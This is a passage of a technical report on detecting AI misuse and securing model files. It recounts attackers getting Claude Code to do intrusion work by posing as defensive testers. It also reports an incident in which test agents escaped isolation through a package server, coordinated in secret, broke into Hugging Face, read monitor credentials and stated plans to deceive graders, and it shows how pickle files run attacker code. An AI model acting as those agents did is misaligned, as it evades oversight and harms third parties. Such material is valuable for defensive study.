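| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in refusals depends on which design the final one is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

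The drop in vulnerability rates is weaker evidence of better protection than it appears, because the counts are so small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the rebuilt one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Specialists working outside the reward scheme did find such attacks on the design with two classifiers.

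### Clio and patterns across conversations

A classifier can find only the kinds of misuse that its developers trained it to recognise. To find others, somebody has to look at what people use the model for, but reading their conversations would intrude on their privacy. Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations in groups so that analysts don't have to read them. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of how to extract private information from the system, describe how it works:

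1. A language model writes a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details.
2. A program computes an embedding of each description and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster.
4. Clio discards clusters with few conversations (for example, under 50) or few users.
5. Another model scores each summary for privacy from 1, for a summary that contains names or locations, to 5, for one with only general details.

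*Clio* (2024) reports that its system reconstructed the known mix of subjects in a set of artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, the system revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that scored each one separately had little to detect. The system also exposed false alarms by other safeguards, which had flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat rules of fantasy games.

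The privacy steps can fail together for the same reason that classifiers do. If one model doesn't recognise an unusual detail as personal, a similar model may also miss it when checking the summary. *Clio* acknowledges this risk and adds that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any member. The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual requests but also hides a lone attacker whose conversations resemble nobody else's.

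### Harm spread over many requests

Someone preparing a fraud might ask for a list of a company's suppliers, then for the usual format of its email addresses, then for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Each request is ordinary, so assessing them separately gives no reason to stop any of them.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary customer to send each of the requests that a user makes. After one request, the odds that the user is an attacker are about 1.5 in 10,000. If the requests are independent evidence, 30 of them multiply the original odds by 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, which raises the probability that the user is an attacker to 95%. To do this calculation, the operator needs to store only a running total for each account.

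A user's requests are not independent, since a security consultant may send 30 similar ones for a legitimate reason. A total across requests also cannot show whether several harmless ones form a plan. To detect such a plan, a model or an analyst has to read the requests together, so the operator must keep their text or a good summary. If the attacker uses several accounts, the operator also has to link them.

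In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. They told the model that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests, then gave it the attack as a series of small technical tasks. According to Anthropic, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

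The content of the requests was a poor signal of misuse, since authorised testers ask for the same things. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The attackers' agents sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, a rate no human team could match. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. It did not publish the rule that flagged the activity, so outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate testing firms it would also flag.

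AI companies describe similar cases in other threat reports about accounts they have banned. Anthropic's report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it. OpenAI's report of October 2025 describes Russian-speaking users who were developing malware. The model refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for pieces of code that were each harmless on their own. Such reports show which signals have worked, but they cover only attackers whom the companies caught, so nobody can calculate a true positive rate from them.

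### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model hub, during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments with no direct internet access and without the safeguards it applies to customer traffic. The agents used Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, took part.

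The following events come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory and searched the network for open connections | An alert led staff to the test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue |
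| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An alert led staff to an unauthorised user, and they rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert at 12:03 led staff to start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
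| 20 July | | Staff linked the activity to the break-in |

OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's data to connect its own agents to the theft. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

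OpenAI's detectors had worked at least twice before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these detections as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The test had agents practise attacks, which makes the decision on 27 June easier to understand. Staff would expect those agents to search for open connections, so the alert could look like the test working as planned. In July, staff found and repaired a compromised server, but the agents went back to the same tasks, and those leading incident response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating.

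In a staged monitor that ends with human review, the overall true positive rate is the product of the rates at each stage, including the reviewer's, because misuse is not stopped if the reviewer dismisses a correct alarm.

The records that OpenAI examined afterwards contained much stronger evidence. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that the agents looked for outside help when they were stuck. OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning from millions of training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the research model, and that when models meant to deceive the graders, their reasoning stated this openly. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on its staff's use of programming agents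 and had not monitored all research workloads.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two research firms published their own reports on the same day as OpenAI. OpenAI identifies these outside reviewers of the investigation as METR and Redwood Research, which assessed the agents' behaviour.

### Monitoring agents after the break-in

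OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new staged monitor. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

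OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that they are false alarms. If staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

A pause after an hour may still come too late. On 11 July, the agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data. But they took another 11 hours to run their first command on those servers, so a pause after an hour could have prevented most of the damage. On 19 July, between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A monitor therefore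 needs separate protection from the agents it observes.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it made this assessment. A better test would use forms of misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitor adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. In August, OpenAI required the monitor for reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It required the monitor for all internal use of Astra with tools because it considered that model more dangerous.

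OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all customer traffic in which the model uses tools, at a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitor automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the API simply stops.

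OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security, but has not said how often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives related figures from a simulation based on 54,218 programming tasks by OpenAI staff. Astra generated a new final turn for each task, with simulated tools, and the monitor rated its behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 of the tasks (0.063%) a rating of 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 13.62% of Astra's tasks received a 1 or 2.

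At these rates, the production monitor would stop about one task in 1,600 if it stopped only behaviour rated 3 or higher, and about one in seven if it also stopped behaviour rated 1 or 2. OpenAI has not published the production threshold or the share of these flags that were correct, and customers' tasks may differ from its staff's. It does say that, outside artificial tests, the monitor has given the highest rating, 4, only by mistake, as the base-rate calculation would suggest for very rare behaviour.

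Some alarms are also hard to judge because they depend on whether an action was permitted. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read the company's messages. The monitor rated this 3 because the conversation contained no explicit permission to take the key. A real employee might have had a manager's permission, which a log of the conversation would not show.

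Written reasoning has also become a weaker signal of what a model is doing.

### Traffic that stays invisible

Under zero-retention terms, OpenAI keeps some business customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that the company's existing safeguards for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. An attacker with such an account could split up a campaign, as the GTG-1002 group did, and OpenAI would have no stored conversations to compare.

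Anthropic initially required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since planned a programme in which these customers store the data themselves or with an approved cloud provider. OpenAI is instead testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Both approaches could recover some of the missing history without giving the provider a full set of conversations. How well they detect misuse will depend on what the signal contains and when the provider may ask to see more.

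Misuse is harder to detect when users download the weights, because the developer sees none of the traffic. The developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but a user can switch it off and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot ban the user, because there is no account.

The remaining evidence is in the systems the model is used against. Hugging Face detected the July break-in and revoked stolen credentials before it knew the attackers were OpenAI's agents. The victim of an attack using a privately run model could do the same, but might never find out which model was used or who ran it.

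## Model files that run code when loaded

Loading a model file can harm an operator's computers, because some formats store part of the model as instructions that the computer carries out as it loads the file. The most common of these formats is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. Developers began using it for models because most machine learning code is in Python.

### How a pickle file runs a program

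A model in memory consists of linked Python objects, including layers, settings and tables of weights. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding them. To load the file, a small virtual machine inside Python follows the instructions in order. It keeps its working values on a stack, adding and removing them at the top.

Most pickle instructions only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or arrange what is already there. A few can import a function from any Python library on the computer and call it. Pickle needs these because data alone isn't enough to rebuild some objects. A PyTorch model file, for example, has to call PyTorch's own function for turning stored bytes back into a table of weights.

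The file below is harmless. When someone loads it, the word "Hello" appears on the screen.

| Instruction | What the virtual machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins print` | Imports Python's `print` function | print |
| `MARK` | Marks where the arguments start | print, mark |
| `STRING 'Hello'` | Adds a piece of text | print, mark, 'Hello' |
| `TUPLE` | Gathers everything above the mark into one group | print, ('Hello') |
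| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with that group, which prints the word | None |
| `STOP` | Returns the top item as the loaded object | empty |

An attacker can name a different function, such as one that passes commands to the operating system. The command then runs with the permissions of the person who loaded the file, so it may be able to read their documents and login keys. The file can still rebuild a working model afterwards, so the user may notice nothing.

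Researchers have warned since 2011 that pickle files can run code when loaded, as Kellas, Li and colleagues recount in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have since collected details of users' systems, stolen credentials and given attackers remote control.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers therefore seem to be choosing other formats for new models, while people keep using older models stored as pickle. But the studies counted differently, as Kellas and colleagues judged formats by file names and Qin, Li and colleagues also tested files that had no scan result.

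### Code that arrives with the weights

A model can still come with code after its weights are converted to another format. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains the code for common architectures. For an unusual architecture, the developer can put Python files in the model's repository, and Transformers will download and run them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch Hub, a system for loading models from GitHub, loads a model by downloading its repository and running the loading script in it.

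Configuration files can also cause code to run, even though they contain only text. Keras, another library for building models, saves a model's design in a file that lists each layer and the Python class that implements it. The loading program imports those classes. Unless the program restricts which names it accepts, whoever wrote the file decides what it imports.

Keras offers Lambda layers, which let a developer insert any Python function into a model, for example to convert temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Keras can save the function's compiled code inside the model file, even if the function is malicious.

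Some code runs only when the model makes a prediction, so a check that stops once the model has loaded would miss it. For example, TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations, and researchers have shown that an attacker can use some legitimate TensorFlow operations to read files and send data over the network.

### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and it lists every table of numbers in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

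A table with two rows and three columns of four-byte numbers takes up 24 bytes, so its entry in the header might be:

`{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}`

The loading program copies bytes 0 to 24 of the data into a table of that shape. It can also check that six four-byte numbers take up 24 bytes, and reject the file if the sizes disagree. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a correct loading program runs no code from the file. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have examined the format.

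Two risks remain after a switch to safetensors. The file does not contain the code that defines the model's architecture, so that code has to come from somewhere else. If the insurer from the earlier sections loads a safetensors file with `trust_remote_code=True`, it still runs a stranger's code. The weights can also hold harmful behaviour such as a backdoor, which a later section covers.

Developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for users of older software. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with over 400 million for those with only pickle. Users who download from a repository with both may still load the pickle file, depending on their software and its settings.

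### Formats and settings advertised as safe

Some developers want to share a complete model, including its architecture, in one file without the dangers of pickle. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined how well such efforts work. They compared the official saving methods of five machine learning frameworks and found two that stored the whole model and were claimed to be secure. The first, Keras with its `safe_mode` setting, is supposed to block dangerous Lambda layers. The second, Skops, is a library for saving scikit-learn models that shows the user any unfamiliar types in a file and asks for approval before loading it.

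Both describe the model in JSON instead of pickle. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run any code the attacker chose.

Three of the vulnerabilities were in Keras. Its loader did not adequately check which functions a configuration file could name. After the developers tightened this check, Digregorio and colleagues found that a file could use Keras's own internal functions to turn `safe_mode` off. Keras also ignored `safe_mode` when loading models in its older HDF5 format, and did not warn the user.

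Two vulnerabilities in Skops arose because the names the library checked differed from the functions it then used, so a user could approve a harmless-looking type and run something else. The third was in a tool for writing model documentation, which switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not in the expected format.

The developers have fixed all six, but users are slow to update. Versions of Keras from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, because "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

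JSON could not prevent these attacks because the loading programs turned the text back into Python functions. A format that can represent almost any Python object has much the same problem as pickle, whatever its encoding. Formats with a narrower purpose are safer. ONNX, for example, limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations. It therefore cannot represent every model, and scikit-learn's developers recommend it only for making predictions, not for further training.

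PyTorch and Keras can also save the weights alone, which removes most of the danger from the file. The user then needs the architecture's code from another source, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user must trust that source instead.

Many users seem to trust that a setting does what its name says. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the survey was about security. On average, respondents rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with `safe_mode` off and 7.8 with it on. The share who worried about the model running arbitrary code fell from 83% with it off to 15% with it on. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

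Nearly three quarters of the respondents also said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading their own demonstration attacks, with the company's permission, several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. Hugging Face labeled two working attacks on Skops "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labeled as "Unsafe" harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing.

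### Scanning a file before loading it

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them. The simplest kind checks each function the file would import against a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions and flags any file that imports one. Fickling has a list of permitted functions and flags any file that imports something else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list.

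Researchers have repeatedly evaded such scanners. The scanners also raise many false alarms, because harmless and malicious files can import the same functions. One example is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images, needs it to rebuild part of the model. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function that the file never names directly. A scanner that relies on a list of functions must either forbid `getattr` and flag harmless YOLO models, or permit it and miss some attacks.

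Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that examines what a file does with each function. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO calls the library's ordinary loading function, so that it finds the same pickle instructions the library would run, and intercepts them before they start.
2. It follows the routine instructions. When one would import or call a function that is not on PyTorch's list of safe ones, DITTO records the function and its arguments without calling it.
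3. It discards the steps that have no bearing on the recorded functions. This reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether they fit the normal rebuilding of a model.

In the YOLO11 file, DITTO detected that `getattr` fetched a detection layer's calculation, and it classified the file as benign. In a malicious file, it detected that `eval`, which runs text as code, received text the attacker had written.

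Qin and colleagues tested the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 91.6% | 4.9% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.25 s |
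| DITTO | 100% | 100% | 0.7% | 4.21 s |

ModelScan flagged about 76 of the 92 malicious files. It failed to scan about nine others, and its detection rate looks better than it was because it leaves those files out. Operators who use ModelScan should treat a failed scan as a sign that the file may be malicious.

DITTO was much more accurate, but its results depend on the language model used to read the steps. The table shows its results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. DeepSeek produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in 7 of them it labelled the file malicious after generating an explanation of why the file was harmless.

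An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this with a comment claiming that the dangerous step was a standard part of loading, but DITTO still flagged the file. They describe the test as preliminary, and a determined attacker would try many more wordings.

### Restricting what a file may call

A restricted loader replaces the ordinary virtual machine with one that calls only functions on a permitted list, so it does not need to detect whether a file is malicious. Loading stops at a call to any other function, which also prevents some harmless models from working.

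PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, permits a short list of PyTorch functions for rebuilding tables of numbers. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Users can add functions to the list, but they have to decide which ones are safe. Some developers turn the protection off instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables the weights-only loader in its loading function because its models need functions that are not on the list. Someone who loads a Flair model may not know that the protection is off.

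Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which kinds of objects its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model, PickleBall allows only the functions on the list. A Flair model can then call the functions Flair needs, but a file that tries to run an operating-system command will fail to load.

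In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, PickleBall blocked every malicious file and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. Of the 51 harmless models it refused, 36 were YOLO models. PickleBall also only guarantees protection against the functions it excludes. An attacker could still try to combine the functions a library needs in a harmful way, though this is harder than being free to name any function.

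### Watching a model load and run

A malicious file may be hard to recognise from its contents, but to do damage it usually has to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Programs do these things by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls, which another program can record. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a detector built using such records.

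Monitoring of this kind tends to raise many false alarms for most software, because different programs do very different things. Models are more predictable, since loading a PyTorch model mostly involves reading its file and reserving memory, whether the model translates text or recognises faces. The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new action by hand before adding it to a list of expected ones. They made a separate list, with between 4 and 21 entries, for each combination of framework and stage, such as loading with Keras or predicting with TensorFlow. RE-MOAT reports any action that isn't on the relevant list.

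RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in its first test, including ones that ran only during prediction. The researchers had not based any of its rules on these attacks. They then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious.

The large test does not show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged. They also left out about 10,800 files that needed extra libraries, and did not run the models after loading them.

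The 23 files make up about 0.03% of the collection, which gives a rough idea of how rare malicious models are and therefore how much false alarms matter. If a collection of that size contained only 23 malicious pickle files, a scanner with DITTO's error rates would flag all 23 along with about 546 harmless files, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. PickleScan would raise about 22,400 false alarms.

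The researchers also compared RE-MOAT with other tools on a slightly changed version of PickleBall's test set. They reclassified 21 of the "malicious" files as harmless because 18 did little more than print a message and the other three could not do any harm as they stood. The table gives the results with both sets of labels. "Stopped" means that a tool flagged a file or refused to load it.

| Tool | Malicious stopped, original labels | Harmless stopped, original labels | Malicious stopped, new labels | Harmless stopped, new labels |
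|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 91.2% | 6.3% | 91.5% | 12.7% |
| Fickling | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Weights-only loading | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 42.5% |
| PickleBall | 100% | 20.5% | 100% | 26.5% |
| ModelTracer | 52.5% | 0.4% | 71.2% | 0.4% |
| RE-MOAT | 73.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels. The labels are reasonable for a tool that looks for damage, since printing a message does no damage. But a model file has no good reason to print a message through `eval`, and a user would probably want to know about it. An attacker could also be testing whether the method works before uploading something worse.

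ModelTracer, an earlier tool that also records system calls, did worse because it looks for a short list of suspicious actions instead of anything unexpected. Fickling's false alarm rate was 37.8% in this study and 99.5% in Qin and colleagues' test. The two studies probably used different modes of Fickling. Its results in this study are identical to those of weights-only loading, whereas Qin and colleagues used a default list that permits only a few basic functions.

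RE-MOAT has to run the file and only records what happens, so an operator needs to use it on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable. RE-MOAT also has no defence against a malicious file that checks whether it is being monitored and, if so, behaves normally. Other kinds of malware do this, but the researchers knew of no model file that did.

These defences complement each other. The insurer could accept only safetensors files where they exist and use a restricted loader for the rest. If the loader blocked a model that the insurer needed, the insurer could scan the file with a tool such as DITTO and then watch it load on an isolated machine.

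### How developers use flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues followed 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face, and their study gives some idea of how often developers take such precautions. The researchers took the list of models from a database run by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner checks files on Hugging Face.

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact name of each model and found 3,757 of the names in 21,313 places across the 5,040 projects. Another 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face also referred to flagged models, and 111 of the GitHub projects published software packages, mostly ready-to-run containers, which could spread the models further. The researchers identified the 419 fine-tuned derivatives from Hugging Face's records of which model each developer had started from.

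To study how developers loaded the models, Nguyen and colleagues examined only Python files, excluding test code. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same marker and converted each file into a graph of how data moved through it. A program then searched the graphs for recurring patterns around the marker. In many files, the name went straight into a loading function. In others, it passed through a variable or another function first. Some files checked a condition before loading, but only for purposes such as choosing which model to load or finding out whether a copy was already on the disk.

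The researchers then found 553 loading steps that could trigger the problem the scanner had reported. Of these, 272 used functions that offered no relevant safeguard, 261 left an available safeguard unset or turned it off, and 20 concerned code that could run during prediction. Separately, 48 loading steps with Transformers set `trust_remote_code=True`.

Some of the 261 may be safer than they look. Nguyen and colleagues counted a PyTorch loading step as unsafe if the developer had not requested weights-only loading, but PyTorch has used weights-only loading by default since version 2.6. The danger of such a step therefore depends on which version of PyTorch the project installs.

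The search also could not establish that anyone had run the code, because a model's name in a file may belong to an option that nobody selects. But the search missed projects that assemble the name while running or keep their code private.

A larger uncertainty is how many of the 16,977 models are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues relied on the database's automatic labels, and a scanner may flag a file that could run harmful code, without evidence that it does. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, or roughly 3.7%. That is over 100 times the share of files that RE-MOAT flagged. The two figures measure different things because Protect AI also looks for backdoors, which do not attack the computer. Even so, most flagged models are probably not attacks.

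Qin and colleagues' results support this. In the popular recent repositories they studied, 21 pickle files had Hugging Face's "unsafe" label. The researchers read all 21 by hand and found no malicious instructions. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr`. YOLO11, which DITTO judged benign, is also the most reused model in Nguyen and colleagues' list, so nearly a quarter of the derivatives (100 of 419) come from a model that may well be harmless.

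The way developers load these models is a risk even if the models are harmless today. If a program downloads the latest version of a pickle file each time it starts and loads it without restrictions, anyone who takes over the publisher's account can run code on every machine that uses the program. Hugging Face recommends that users always download one specific version, which would stop a later replacement from reaching them. A signature, which the next section explains, could show who published the original.

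## Hashes, signatures and build records for models

A signature lets a user check that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. Most published models consist of several files. The weights may take up dozens, and others hold the settings, the vocabulary for splitting text into tokens, and sometimes code. A change to any of them can change what the model does, so the signature has to cover them all.

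### Signing a model with several files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with four steps for the publisher:

1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
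3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher uploads the signed manifest next to the model, usually as a file called `model.sig`.

The user downloads the model and `model.sig`, and gives the checking program the identity of the expected signer. The program checks that this signer signed the manifest, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Naming the signer is essential because anyone can produce a valid signature of their own.

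Signing each file separately would be less secure than signing a manifest that covers them all. *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (Red Hat, 2025) points out that someone could combine correctly signed files that were never meant to work together, such as new weights and an old configuration. Signing the whole model as one block would prevent this, but users would have to download all of it to check any part. With a manifest, a user who needs only the safetensors files can check those and ignore the pickle copies.

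Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, measured how long signing takes. Their program splits a large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ of one gigabyte, hashes them in parallel and then hashes the results together:

H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. The 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes. Hashing took nearly all of that time, and signing added about half a second. The time rises steeply once a model no longer fits in the server's memory, because the program then has to read it from disk. Checking a signature takes about 6 milliseconds, but the user also has to hash the files.

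### A swapped configuration file

Suppose the insurer downloads a signed model with three files, and an intruder at the hub has replaced the configuration. The new configuration points the loading program to the intruder's repository for the architecture's code. The hashes in this example are invented.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 41c7… | 41c7… |
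| `config.json` | b20e… | 7d95… |
| `tokenizer.json` | e83a… | e83a… |

An OMS check can fail at `config.json` even when the weights match. Red Hat demonstrated a simpler case when it signed one of IBM's Granite models and deleted its `config.json`, and the program reported a signature mismatch. Many other protections would miss such changes because, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, they rarely cover text files such as templates and configurations.

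The intruder could try to get around the check by writing 7d95… into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it. If they signed the altered manifest themselves, the signature would be valid but come from the wrong signer. They could also delete `model.sig`, which would make the model look like the many that nobody has signed. The insurer therefore needs to reject unsigned models, at least from publishers that normally sign.

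Restoring an older release with its original signature would work better for the intruder. The signature is genuine, but it doesn't show that the publisher has since fixed a fault in that release. To prevent this attack, the insurer has to know which version it should be getting.

The intruder could also alter the files on the insurer's own disk after the check. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of technology companies, therefore recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that users check a model again just before loading it into memory.

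### Short-lived certificates and ordinary keys

A signature is only as secure as the private key behind it. Publishers traditionally keep one key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in their name. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The publisher's program creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking.
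2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that login. It is typically valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and no longer needs the private key.
5. The program adds the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, which returns a proof that the entry is there.

Users can check the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. The log is a Merkle tree like the one described for an operator's records, so Sigstore cannot alter an old entry without detection. The login can belong to an automated training job instead of a person.

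Sigstore's design shifts the risk from theft of a signing key to takeover of the publisher's login. Someone who takes over the publisher's Google account can sign models as the publisher, but each signature creates an entry in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who tries to release a model under the company's name. The company can find the entry if it monitors the log. If nobody monitors it, the log only helps to establish later what happened.

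OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates. These work without an outside login service or internet access, and they keep a company's releases out of a public log. But the publisher has to protect the private key, and users need a trustworthy way to get the public key. They can't take it from `model.sig`, because an attacker who replaced that file would have put their own key in it. Ordinary keys therefore suit a company that signs models for its own use, while Sigstore is probably easier for publishers who don't know their users. Companies can also run a private copy of Sigstore.

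### Records of how a model was made

A signed manifest establishes who released a model, but not how they made it. A signed statement can also cover the model's origin. The in-toto attestation, a common format for such statements, has a subject that lists the files and their hashes and a predicate that contains a claim about them. An OMS manifest is itself an in-toto statement, so publishers can add further claims to it.

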